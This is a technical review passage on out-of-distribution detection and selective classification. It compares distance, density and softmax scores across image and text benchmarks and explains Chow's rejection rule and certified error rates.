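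Mahalanobis++ wins most often, but NNGuide is a safer choice because its average regret is lower. The benchmark defines a score's regret on each combination as the gap between its AUGRC and that of the best score. In thousandths, the average regret was 4.6 for NNGuide, 7.2 for Mahalanobis++ and 16.0 for the plain Mahalanobis score. Mahalanobis++ must therefore do much worse than the best score on some networks. It was the best single choice for the ViT-B, Swin and ConvNeXt families, but fDBD was better for the ResNet-50s.

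Kim and Yoon found that SCALE's performance depends even more on the network. SCALE enlarges an input's features by an amount that depends on how they are distributed, then computes energy. On a ResNet-50 it had the highest average AUROC in their main comparison, 0.904, ahead of MahaVar's 0.882. Its average fell to 0.636 on Swin-B, where MahaVar reached 0.895, and to 0.686 on ViT-B, where MahaVar reached 0.882.

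Across the three networks, the scores compare as follows on the other near dataset, NINCO, and on two far ones:

| Score | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | OpenImage-O (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.788 | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| KNN | 0.810 | 0.888 | 0.882 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.780 | 0.849 | 0.847 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.856 | 0.957 | 0.928 |
| MahaVar | 0.869 | 0.968 | 0.933 |

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss many OOD inputs. On NINCO, Mahalanobis++ has an AUROC of 0.856 but an FPR of 62%. The OpenImage-O results for MahaVar and KNN may also be slightly inflated, because Kim and Yoon tuned both methods on validation images from that dataset.

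With CIFAR-100 as the training set, average AUROCs were 0.669 for the plain Mahalanobis score, 0.784 for KNN, 0.787 for MSP, 0.828 for Mahalanobis++ and 0.838 for MahaVar. KNN did no better than MSP, although it had scored highest of the five on CIFAR-10.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested two large pretrained encoders, CLIP and DINOv2 (which learned from images without labels). They froze both encoders and trained only a linear classifier on top for each of the four smaller datasets. Mahalanobis++ was the best single score on far data, with an average regret of 0.85, and ViM was the best on near data, with 6.03. The much higher regret on near data means no single score worked well across all the near tests.

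Neither set of large-scale comparisons includes DDU. The DDU paper's ImageNet results cover only ImageNet-O and don't show how DDU compares with Mahalanobis++ or KNN.

### Choosing a detector from the geometry of the features

Developers often have no OOD data to compare scores on, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to use the training features and the classifier's weights to predict which detectors would work well. They took eight measurements related to neural collapse. Six measure how equal the lengths and angles are among the class means and among the weight vectors, one measures the spread within classes, and one measures how well the weights align with the class means.

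For each score, a logistic regression fitted to the VGG-13 networks uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the score belongs to the leading group for a new network. Every score with a probability of at least 0.5 goes on a shortlist. CTM tends to be shortlisted when classes form tight clusters and the weights line up with the class means, and fDBD when the weights and means don't line up, presumably because the decision boundaries then contain information that the class means lack.

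The main test used 56 ResNet-18 networks that the predictor had never seen. The shortlists contained about eight of the 22 scores, and the table gives average regret in thousandths:

| Choice | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Best score on a random shortlist of equal size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| CTM, the best single score | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |

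The comparison with CTM makes the predictor look better than it is, because a shortlist's regret counts only its best member, and a developer without OOD data can't tell which of the eight is best. The random shortlist is a fairer comparison. The predictor's regret is still about a third lower than the random shortlist's on near and mid data and two thirds lower on far data, so the geometry does contain useful information.

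The predicted shortlist's advantage over a random one mostly disappears on other kinds of network. On the 47 ImageNet networks, its regret was 1.05, compared with 1.25 for a random shortlist. On the fine-tuned transformers, it did worse than a random shortlist, with a regret of 3.01 compared with 2.08. The reconstruction scores that work on transformers rarely work well on VGG-13 networks, so the predictor seldom recommends them. For now, the method is useful for choosing among scores on convolutional networks similar to those it learned from.

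### The case against feature distance

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't solve feature collapse. A distance score measures how far an input's features are from the training features, not whether the input comes from another distribution.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified these with 95% accuracy. The OOD inputs were dogs. Their features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

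To measure this overlap on ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on familiar and OOD features and tested it on new ones. Even this "oracle" made errors on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the standard thousand. Strictly, its remaining error is a limit only for linear scores, although Li and colleagues treat it as a limit for every feature-based score. If OOD features surrounded a cluster of familiar features, a linear classifier could not separate the two, but distance from the cluster's centre could.

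Their other objection is that some features are irrelevant to detecting OOD inputs. They reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions, computed from familiar and OOD images together, and chose the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But with a ViT-S/16, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A developer who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will look like therefore can't know which directions to keep.

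The same argument applies to density-based scores, because the best possible score is the ratio of the OOD density to the training density, and a density model such as DDU's estimates only the training density. In Li and colleagues' example, familiar inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from one with mean 2 and the same variance. Ranking larger numbers as more likely to be OOD gives an AUROC of 0.921. Ranking by the true training density gives only 0.855, because large negative numbers also rank as likely to be OOD.

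Using that better score requires knowing which side the OOD inputs lie on. If their mean were −2, that score's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the density's would stay at 0.855. Density is therefore a reasonable choice when the OOD distribution is unknown, even though it is rarely the best score for any particular distribution.

Li and colleagues also found that a better density fit can make detection worse in a real network. They fitted the Mahalanobis score's Gaussians to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the covariance with one that treats all directions equally. The fit to in-distribution data got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Methods that judge their density model by how well it fits the training data may therefore choose a worse detector. The conflict between fit and detection may partly reflect the irregular feature lengths that Mahalanobis++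 corrects.

### Larger models, hybrid scores and OOD examples

These errors decrease slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, the largest of which was a DINOv2 ViT-G/14. With that model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still below 95%, and the best of six ordinary scores was lower than the oracle's. The FPR of MSP on the same data fell from 77% with a ResNet-50 to 56% with the largest model.

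Some of the improvement from pretraining may arise because the network has already seen the "unknown" classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some networks use for pretraining. In a comparison of 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher OOD AUROCs than others with similar accuracy. An AUROC measured on classes seen in pretraining is weak evidence of how the network will handle objects that are new to it.

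Hybrid scores combine features with logits because each may detect inputs the other misses. Li and colleagues tried simply adding the normalised Mahalanobis score and MSP. This helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD, and ViM was similarly inconsistent. When a dog's features match a cat's, its logits match too, so combining them can't help. Kim and Yoon's results are somewhat more favourable to ViM. Its average AUROC is 0.859, compared with 0.808 for MSP and 0.802 for the plain Mahalanobis score, but it falls slightly below MSP on SSB-Hard.

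Training on examples of OOD inputs works only if later OOD inputs resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unknown" class. It classified bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the network to give uncertain predictions on a varied set of OOD images. It improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that looked different from the training images.

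The recent benchmarks suggest that Li and colleagues' critique is too pessimistic about what can be learned from in-distribution data, though they don't address it directly. In Kim and Yoon's tests, rescaling the features to unit length, which uses no OOD data, raised the Mahalanobis score's average AUROC from 0.849 to 0.957 on iNaturalist and from 0.645 to 0.715 on SSB-Hard. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also used only the training features to keep the main directions and remove irrelevant ones. This lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUGRC on VGG-13 by about 0.024 and helped in 50 of 64 comparisons, though not enough to put the score in any leading group. Both changes reduce the errors that come from measuring distance badly, but neither can recover a difference between cats and dogs that the network never learned.

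## Why can a good out-of-distribution detector miss a classifier's errors?

OOD detectors and selective classifiers both rank inputs from least to most suspect, but a selective classifier should rank them by the probability that its prediction is wrong, while an OOD detector should rank them by how much more likely they are under the OOD distribution than under the training distribution. A score can therefore be very good at one task and poor at the other, even when it is computed from the exact probabilities.

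### Chow's rule

Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier's prediction for x is wrong:

r(x) = 1 − p(ŷ | x)

Here ŷ is the predicted class, p(ŷ | x) is its true probability, which may differ from the softmax probability, and r(x) = 1 − p(ŷ | x) is the probability of error. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. Accepting x then has an expected loss of r(x), so the system should reject x whenever r(x) > c, which is Chow's rule. If referring a scan to a doctor is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should refer every scan with more than a 10% chance of error.

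For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in terms of the probability of the positive class. The system predicts "positive" if this probability is above 1 − c, predicts "negative" if it is below c, and rejects anything in between. With c = 0.2, the system predicts "positive" at both 0.88 and 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

Many developers have a target error rate or coverage instead of a rejection cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same rule is best for all three goals, and only the threshold changes. To see why for a fixed coverage, suppose the system accepts an input with a 30% chance of error and rejects an equally common one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two keeps the coverage the same and lowers the selective risk. No swap can lower the risk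 further once every accepted input has a lower r(x) than every rejected one.

The rule works for any fixed classifier, even a poor one, as long as r(x) is that classifier's own error probability. It also depends only on the order of the inputs. Franc and colleagues call any score that ranks inputs in the same order as r(x) a proper uncertainty score. Its values needn't be probabilities, so a distance could qualify if larger distances always meant a higher chance of error. (The rule can also take the form of a threshold on a density ratio, as *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows.)

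### Two classes on a line

Suppose each input is a single number x from one of two equally likely classes. Both classes are normal with variance 1, and their means are −2 and 2. The best classifier predicts the first class when x is negative and the second when x is positive. The density and the error probability are

p(x) = ½ N(x; −2, 1) + ½ N(x; 2, 1)

r(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(4|x|))

| x | Density | Error probability | Mahalanobis score |
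|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.000000002 | 9 |

Density and Mahalanobis scores both reject x = 5 before x = 0, although the chance of error at x = 5 is about two in a billion. Chow's rule rejects x = 0 first because the prediction there has a 50% chance of being wrong.

Before the density score rejects x = 0, it rejects every input beyond about ±3.6. These make up 5.3% of all inputs, and each has less than a one-in-a-million chance of error. The selective risk therefore goes up slightly:

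| Coverage | Random rejection | Density | Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.28% | 2.28% | 2.28% |
| 94.7% | 2.28% | 2.40% | 0.76% |
| 90% | 2.28% | 1.13% | 0.35% |

At 90% coverage, rejecting by density does better than rejecting at random because the gap between the two classes is also fairly sparse. This advantage depends on how far apart the classes are. With means of −1 and 1, there is no gap and the density is highest at x = 0, so a density score would reject that input last even though it is the most ambiguous.

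*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. The inputs lie on a line, with one stretch where the target is very noisy and another where training data are sparse. Since the true function, noise and densities are all known, the best possible scores for rejection and for OOD detection can be calculated exactly. The best rejection score mostly rejects the noisy stretch, and the best OOD score rejects the sparse one. When each score rejects 20% of the inputs, at most 1% of the inputs rejected by either are rejected by both. Because the example was designed to separate the two tasks, it doesn't show how much they usually differ.

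### The case for density

In the two-class example, the true probabilities are known, but a trained network has to estimate them, and its estimates can be badly wrong where training data is sparse. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors.

It helps to split the error probability into two parts, as *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* does:

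r(x) = Bayes risk + excess risk

The Bayes risk is the error probability of the best possible classifier, and it comes from ambiguity. The excess risk is the additional error probability from using an imperfect classifier. If the true probabilities of "cat" and "dog" are 0.9 and 0.1, predicting "cat" has a Bayes risk of 0.1 and no excess risk. Predicting "dog" has the same Bayes risk and an excess risk of 0.8.

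Low density is a reason to suspect excess risk. With 10,000 training inputs in the two-class example, about 108 fall within 0.1 of x = 0, but only about four fall within 0.1 of x = 5. Four examples are too few to estimate the label frequencies there reliably. If a fifth of the inputs near x = 5 belonged to the first class, all four examples would still come from the second class 41% of the time. The classifier's reported error probability of two in a billion at x = 5 therefore depends on the pattern it learned near the boundary continuing that far out.

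Softmax scores can't show when this assumption fails, because they depend on it. Density can at least flag inputs for which the assumption is untested, if their features are unusual.

### When does low density predict error?

Low density is useful for rejection if the classifier's predictions get worse in sparse regions, but they may not. In the original two-class example, the pattern continues into the sparse region, and the classifier is almost perfect at x = 5.

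The sparse regions must also contain enough test inputs to affect the overall error rate. Inputs above x = 5 make up only 0.07% of the data. If half of them belonged to the first class, this would add 0.03 percentage points to an overall error rate of 2.28%. If a shift in the data raised their share to 10%, they would add 5 points and cause most of the classifier's errors. Density should therefore be more useful under shift than on familiar data, if the shift moves inputs to places where the classifier fails.

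Finally, a density score can miss errors on ambiguous inputs when those inputs are common in the training data. It accepts the blended digits in Dirty-MNIST, for example, because they lie in dense regions. If the features have collapsed, even an unusual input can appear to be in a dense region.

New classes automatically meet the first condition because every prediction for them is wrong. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) shows that when a test set mixes known and unknown classes, the best rule uses both the error probability and the relative densities.

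### How the two tasks rank real methods

Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen uncertainty methods, including DDU, SNGP and deep ensembles, on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their test set, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty human labels for each image. The share of people who disagree with the network's prediction is an estimate of r(x). They could therefore normalise AURC so that ranking images by r(x), as in Chow's rule, scores zero.

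DDU's density ranked first of fourteen methods at detecting far OOD data, with an AUROC of 0.935, but fourth at rejection, with a normalised AURC of 0.311. SWAG, which averages predictions over many versions of a network's weights, ranked twelfth at detecting far OOD data and second at rejection. Across all fourteen methods, the rank correlation between rejection and OOD detection was 0.40 for near data and 0.16 for far data. A method's far OOD AUROC is therefore a weak predictor of how well it ranks errors on ordinary images.

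DDU's fourth place somewhat overstates its relative performance. The comparison used each method's epistemic score, which for several methods ranks errors much worse than the aleatoric score from the same network. If each method were judged by its best score, DDU would come sixth.

However, some of the results favour density. DDU's density ranked errors better than its own aleatoric score, which had a normalised AURC of 0.340. Density and softmax uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.64, so images with low density also tended to be ambiguous. This fits the two-class example, where the gap between the classes is sparse and ambiguous.

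Detectors that were better at identifying OOD data also tended to be better at ranking images by excess risk. The rank correlation between the two was 0.53 for near OOD data and 0.34 for far OOD data. Low density and excess risk are therefore related in practice, but one is not a reliable substitute for the other.

### A perfect OOD detector

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect OOD detector. They used the known origin of each test image to reject every OOD image and accept every in-distribution one.

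They used networks that Lee and colleagues had already trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and paired each dataset with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial images. With two network designs, a DenseNet and a ResNet, this gave 54 tests. In each test they measured two quantities:

recall = (errors rejected) / (all errors)

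precision = (errors rejected) / (all inputs rejected)

On new classes, every prediction the detector rejected was wrong, so precision was always 1. But the median recall over the 18 tests was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. The missed errors were all on ordinary images. Recall was even lower on altered and adversarial images, and precision fell too, because the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

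The recall figures depend heavily on how common OOD images are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6.3% of ordinary images. If half of the test images come from new classes, a perfect detector catches 94% of all errors. If only 1% do, it catches 14%, because most errors are then on ordinary images. Test sets with many OOD images therefore make a detector look more useful than it is where they are rare.

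Guérin and colleagues also report how a ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls as images get brighter, starting from 93.7% on the originals. For equal numbers of original and brightened images, these accuracies imply the following results for a perfect detector:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 55.2% | 0.88 | 0.45 |
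| 4 | 37.9% | 0.91 | 0.62 |

At a factor of 2, four out of five rejected predictions are correct. At a factor of 3, the detector accepts half of all images with an error rate of 6.3%. A system that could identify every error would accept 74% of the images and make no mistakes.

The brightened images also show that the OOD label can be arbitrary, since no natural brightness threshold separates OOD images from the rest. Jaeger and colleagues add that a score does better on standard OOD tests when it ranks misclassified familiar images as safe, because those images are labeled "in-distribution".

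Guérin and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared six real detectors, including MSP and the Mahalanobis score, across the 54 tests. The detectors' relative performance differed between OOD detection and error detection. For example, a method that draws boxes around the training features clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for OOD inputs.

Detectors can miss errors partly because they usually treat every training image as a safe input, including the ones the classifier gets wrong. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving out misclassified training images when fitting the box method raised its average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no change in precision.

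### The gap to a perfect selective classifier

A perfect selective classifier would accept all of its correct predictions before any wrong ones. If its overall accuracy is a, its accuracy at coverage c is

best accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

If a classifier with 80% accuracy rejected its errors first, it could answer 80% of inputs without a mistake, and at 90% coverage it would be right 88.9% of the time. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the selective-classification gap as the difference between this best accuracy and the accuracy a real system achieves at the same coverage. The gap averaged over all coverages equals excess AURC.

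They trace the gap to five sources:

| Source | Cause | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Some labels are ambiguous or noisy | Cleaner or repeated labels |
| Approximation | The classifier is worse than the best possible one | A more capable network |
| Ranking | The score puts inputs in the wrong order | A score that orders them differently |
| Statistical noise | The test set is finite | More test data |
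| Training and shift | Training was imperfect, or the data have changed | Better training, adaptation to new data |

The first three can be written as averages. Let A be the set of inputs the system accepts, and let A* be an equally large set chosen by Chow's rule. With m(x) as the probability of the most likely class and q(x) = 1 − r(x) as the probability that the prediction is correct, the three parts are

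Bayes noise = average of 1 − m(x) over A*

approximation = average of m(x) − q(x) over A*

ranking = (average of q(x) over A*) − (average of q(x) over A)

With an unlimited test set and no shift, these parts add up exactly to the gap at any coverage up to the classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot average the first two parts over A instead, which gives only an upper bound and counts some ranking errors twice. Their formula for the approximation part compares q(x) with the probability of class 1, so it wrongly counts a perfect prediction of class 0 as a large error.

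In the two-class example at 94.7% coverage, the density score has a gap of 2.40 percentage points. Bayes noise accounts for 0.76 points, which would remain even under Chow's rule. Approximation error contributes 0 because the classifier is the best possible. The remaining 1.64 points come from ranking error, because the score rejects inputs in the outer tails instead of the middle.

Experiments on real images support the main sources of the gap between a classifier's accuracy curve and the best accuracy curve. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, the gap was smaller for larger networks than for a small one. The gap was wider on images whose human labels disagreed most, and it grew as image corruption became more severe.

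### Why only a new ranking helps

At a given coverage, only the order of the scores determines which inputs the system accepts. Replacing every score with its square root, or applying any other increasing function, therefore changes neither the accepted set nor the ranking part of the gap.

Calibration adjusts confidence scores so that, for example, predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Many methods do this with an increasing function, which keeps the inputs in the same order, so the probabilities can become more accurate without improving the choice of which inputs to reject. Methods that sort scores into a few bins can make that choice worse, because all inputs in the same bin get the same score.

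Temperature scaling is a partial exception. It divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax, which can change how images rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image has logits 1, 0, −10 and −10, and another has 2.5, 0, 0 and 0. With T = 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.80, so the classifier is less confident about the first image. With T = 2, they are 0.62 and 0.54, so it is less confident about the second. Such reversals usually have little effect. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Deep ensembles reduced the gap the most, because averaging several networks can change the ranking substantially.

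Density and distance scores can also change how inputs are ranked, because they use information that the logits discard. They improve the ranking only if inputs with unusual features are more likely to be misclassified than other inputs with the same softmax score. A developer can check this by training a small model to predict the classifier's errors on held-out data, first from the softmax score alone and then from both scores. If adding the distance score makes the predictions more accurate, that score contains information about errors that the softmax score lacks.

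## Do these scores improve rejection when test data resemble the training data?

These scores mostly don't improve rejection for image classifiers. When test images resemble the training data, softmax scores usually rank errors better than OOD scores do, and adding a distance to a softmax score can make the ranking worse. The main exception is fine-tuned text classifiers, where the Mahalanobis score found errors better than MSP on several datasets, though the size of the gain varies a lot.

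### Adding a distance to softmax scores

Gogulapati's ShiftGuard experiment, from November 2026, tests whether adding a distance to softmax scores helps on CIFAR-10. Its ResNet-18 misclassifies 708 of the 10,000 test images.

Of the 50,000 training images, 45,000 were used to train the network, 2,000 to choose which version of it to keep, and 1,000 each to compute class centres, fit combined scores, and calibrate the rejection threshold. Using separate sets avoids overestimating how well a score or threshold works by testing it on the same images used to set it.

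The distance score standardises each of the 512 features to get a vector u, then measures how far u is from the centre c of the predicted class:

s(x) = √( (1/512) · ‖u − c‖² )

Only correctly classified images contribute to the centres. This score is simpler than the Mahalanobis score because it ignores correlations between features.

Two more scores come from logistic regressions that predict whether the classifier is wrong. One uses MSP and entropy, and the other also uses the distance.

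| Score | Error AUROC | AURC | Errors at 50% coverage | Errors at 80% | Errors at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 | 98 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 0.0185 | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 0.0086 | 8 | 99 | 282 |
| All three | 0.881 | 0.0136 | 34 | 171 | 286 |

The distance contains some information about errors, averaging 0.714 for misclassified images and 0.558 for correctly classified ones. But adding it to MSP and entropy worsened selective prediction, increasing AURC by 59%. Resampling the test images put the loss in error AUROC between 0.035 and 0.049, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the loss.

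The three-part score mainly worsened the ranking of the most confident predictions. At 50% coverage, it accepted 34 errors instead of 8, but at 90% coverage the difference almost disappeared. Gogulapati suggests, without testing it, that the distance reorders confident images whose MSP and entropy values are nearly equal.

The fitted weights support this. Suppose two images have top probabilities of 99.99% and 99.8%, with the rest going to a single other class. According to the softmax, the second is 20 times as likely to be wrong. In the regression, a difference in distance of 0.026 cancels this out, which is about a fifth of the distances' standard deviation of 0.138. The distance therefore largely determines the order of confident images. A regression on the log odds instead of the raw probability might have preserved the softmax's order better, so the poor result may partly reflect how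 the scores were combined.

### Certifying an error rate with few labels

Gogulapati also measured how many images the classifier could accept using each score with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%. The observed error rate on a small calibration set could be low by luck, so the guarantee uses an upper bound U on the true error rate.

Suppose a threshold accepts m calibration images, k of them misclassified. The Clopper–Pearson bound U is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have only a small probability δ′. If there are no errors, this means

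(1 − U)ᵐ = δ′, so U = 1 − δ′^(1/m)

Trying many thresholds creates more chances for a lucky result. The experiment has five scores, 21 thresholds for each and three calibration-set sizes, or 315 rules in total. To keep the chance of any bound failing to at most 5%, the method sets δ′ = 0.05 / 315, about 0.00016. For each score, it then picks the rule with U ≤ 5% that accepts the most calibration images.

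This makes the certificate hard to obtain. A single threshold fixed in advance would need 59 accepted images without an error, but a rule in this experiment needs 171, or 220 if one is an error. A score that accepts a few confident errors therefore soon fails on a small calibration set.

| Score | Test coverage with 250 calibration images | With 500 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
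| Distance | No certified rule | No certified rule | 62.0% |
| All three | No certified rule | 67.7% | 80.6% |

With 1,000 calibration images, the error rate among accepted test images was 2.05% for entropy and 2.21% for the three-part score. Both are well below the 5% target because the certificate is conservative. Coverage differed by about four percentage points, which is roughly one step between neighbouring thresholds, so AURC gives a finer comparison of the scores. At a 10% target, the scores differed little, and the classifier's overall error rate of 7.08% met the target without any rejection.

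The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images. The experiment also used one dataset, one network design and one training run, so it doesn't show how a full Mahalanobis or KNN score would perform.

### Why OOD methods can make error detection worse

A broader comparison points the same way for other OOD methods. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested six of them on familiar images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Four change only the score: ODIN, energy, the largest logit, and ReAct, which limits unusually large features. The other two, LogitNorm and outlier exposure, change the training. The table averages error AUROC over three network designs:

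| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP with ordinary training | 0.921 | 0.865 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.915 | 0.848 |
| LogitNorm | 0.895 | 0.800 |
| Largest logit | 0.884 | 0.808 |
| Energy | 0.881 | 0.800 |
| ReAct | 0.873 | 0.761 |
| ODIN | 0.787 | 0.752 |

MSP with ordinary training had a higher error AUROC than all six methods on every combination of network and dataset. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with two ResNets on ImageNet.

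Their explanation starts from the difference between Chow's rule and the best rule for OOD detection. As in the earlier example of two classes on a line, most errors fall in the gap between the classes, while OOD inputs may lie there or in the outer regions. Rejecting inputs in the gap therefore helps with both tasks, which is why MSP is a reasonable baseline for each. But rejecting inputs in the outer regions helps only with OOD detection.

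This conflict affects real scores such as energy. Suppose a two-class network outputs logits of 5 and 5 for one image, and 5 and 0 for another. Energy is 5.69 for the first and 5.01 for the second, so the first image ranks as more familiar. But the classifier's top probability is only 0.5 for the first image, compared with 0.993 for the second.

Outlier exposure trains the network to separate familiar images from OOD images. Zhu and colleagues argue that this reduces the differences in confidence among familiar images, so the confidence scores of correct and incorrect predictions overlap more.

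The comparison is only indirect evidence about distance and density because it doesn't include Mahalanobis, KNN or DDU. The later benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier includes Mahalanobis scores, and simple probability-based scores were again best at finding misclassified images. DDU is a partial exception, because its density ranked errors on CIFAR-10 somewhat better than its own softmax uncertainty in the later tests by Paplhám and colleagues.

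Better training can help more than a different score. Zhu and colleagues looked for flat minima, where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss. Their method trains against small, harmful changes to the weights and averages the weights from different stages of training. For a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the AURC of MSP from 0.0095 to 0.0053 and raised its error AUROC from 0.901 to 0.941, with almost the same classification accuracy.

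### The Mahalanobis score on text classifiers

The strongest contrary evidence comes from language models fine-tuned to classify text. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) compared the Mahalanobis score with MSP on ELECTRA, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters. The comparison covered four tasks: recognising paraphrases (MRPC), classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), recognising grammatical sentences (CoLA), and labelling which words in news texts belong to names and what kind of name each belongs to (CoNLL-2003).

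The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, averaged over six training runs. Vazhentsev and colleagues add up the risks instead of averaging them, so the values are comparable only within a column.

| Method | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | CoNLL-2003, by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 6.1 |
| MSP, with a training penalty for confident errors | 14.6 | 14.6 | 57.0 | 6.8 |
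| Mahalanobis | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
| Mahalanobis with spectral normalisation | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 7.2 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 4.2 |

The plain Mahalanobis score reduced the area by 39% on MRPC, 27% on SST-2 and 16% on CoLA. With spectral normalisation in the classification head, it did about as well as an ensemble on MRPC and SST-2, and better on CoLA. This version had a small advantage because its settings were tuned to reduce the area on held-out data. On the word-labelling task, both versions did worse than MSP.

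Part of the gain on MRPC came from an unreliable baseline, MSP, whose area had a standard deviation of 8.1 across training runs, compared with 1.3 for the Mahalanobis score. Penalising confident errors during training lowered MSP's area to 14.6, close to the Mahalanobis score's 13.7. But the same penalty made MSP worse on CoLA, so it isn't a general substitute for distance-based scores.

On MRPC, the Mahalanobis score's advantage was larger when the system rejected more sentence pairs. At 80% coverage, the selective risk was about 6.0% with a regularised version of the score and 6.6% with MSP. At 60% coverage, the risks were about 2.5% and 5.3%. The test set has only about 400 sentence pairs, so the gap at 60% coverage is about seven errors.

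### Ambiguous text and a hybrid score

In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) chose tasks where people often disagree about the right label. Five datasets concern toxic or hateful language, and the others cover news topics and the sentiment of reviews. They tested ELECTRA and BERT, another pretrained language model, with five training runs each.

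The hybrid score replaces the raw values of MSP and the distance with ranks, so that neither dominates because of its scale. For most texts it is

s(x) = (1 − α) · (distance rank) + α · (MSP rank)

where a higher rank means a more suspect text. If a text ranks 900th by distance and 300th by MSP, and α = 0.4, its score is 660. For texts very close to the training data, the method uses only the MSP rank. It ranks them against other such texts, or against all texts if their softmax probabilities are very uncertain. It chooses α and the cutoffs by minimising the area under the risk-coverage curve on held-out training data.

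These are the areas for ELECTRA, again as sums:

| Dataset | MSP | Mahalanobis | DDU density | Hybrid of MSP and Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 15.3 | 11.3 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 63.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 433 | 436 | 398 | 383 |
| SST-5 | 446 | 459 | 448 | 434 |
| Jigsaw | 112 | 101 | 171 | 95 |
| Twitter | 887 | 913 | 915 | 878 |
| ImplicitHate | 380 | 386 | 386 | 386 |

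(On the eighth dataset, Amazon Reviews, both distance and density did much worse than MSP.)

Across these seven datasets and both language models, the Mahalanobis score beat MSP in 8 of 14 comparisons. The gain was large for both models only on ParaDetox, and many of the other differences were within the variation between training runs. The hybrid beat MSP in 13 of 14 comparisons, although sometimes by very little. It added less than 5% to prediction time, compared with 400% for an ensemble.

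The Twitter result fits the theory that distance-based scores fail to detect ambiguous inputs. Vazhentsev and colleagues built that test set from posts on which annotators disagreed strongly, and the Mahalanobis score and DDU's density each did worse than MSP with both language models.

A classifier trained on ELECTRA's features to tell test texts from training texts almost completely failed on ParaDetox, ToxiGen, 20 Newsgroups and SST-5, which suggests that the two closely resembled each other in these datasets. The Mahalanobis score beat MSP in six of eight comparisons on these four datasets, but in only two of six on the other three. The hybrid's gains over its component scores were also larger where test and training texts were harder to separate.

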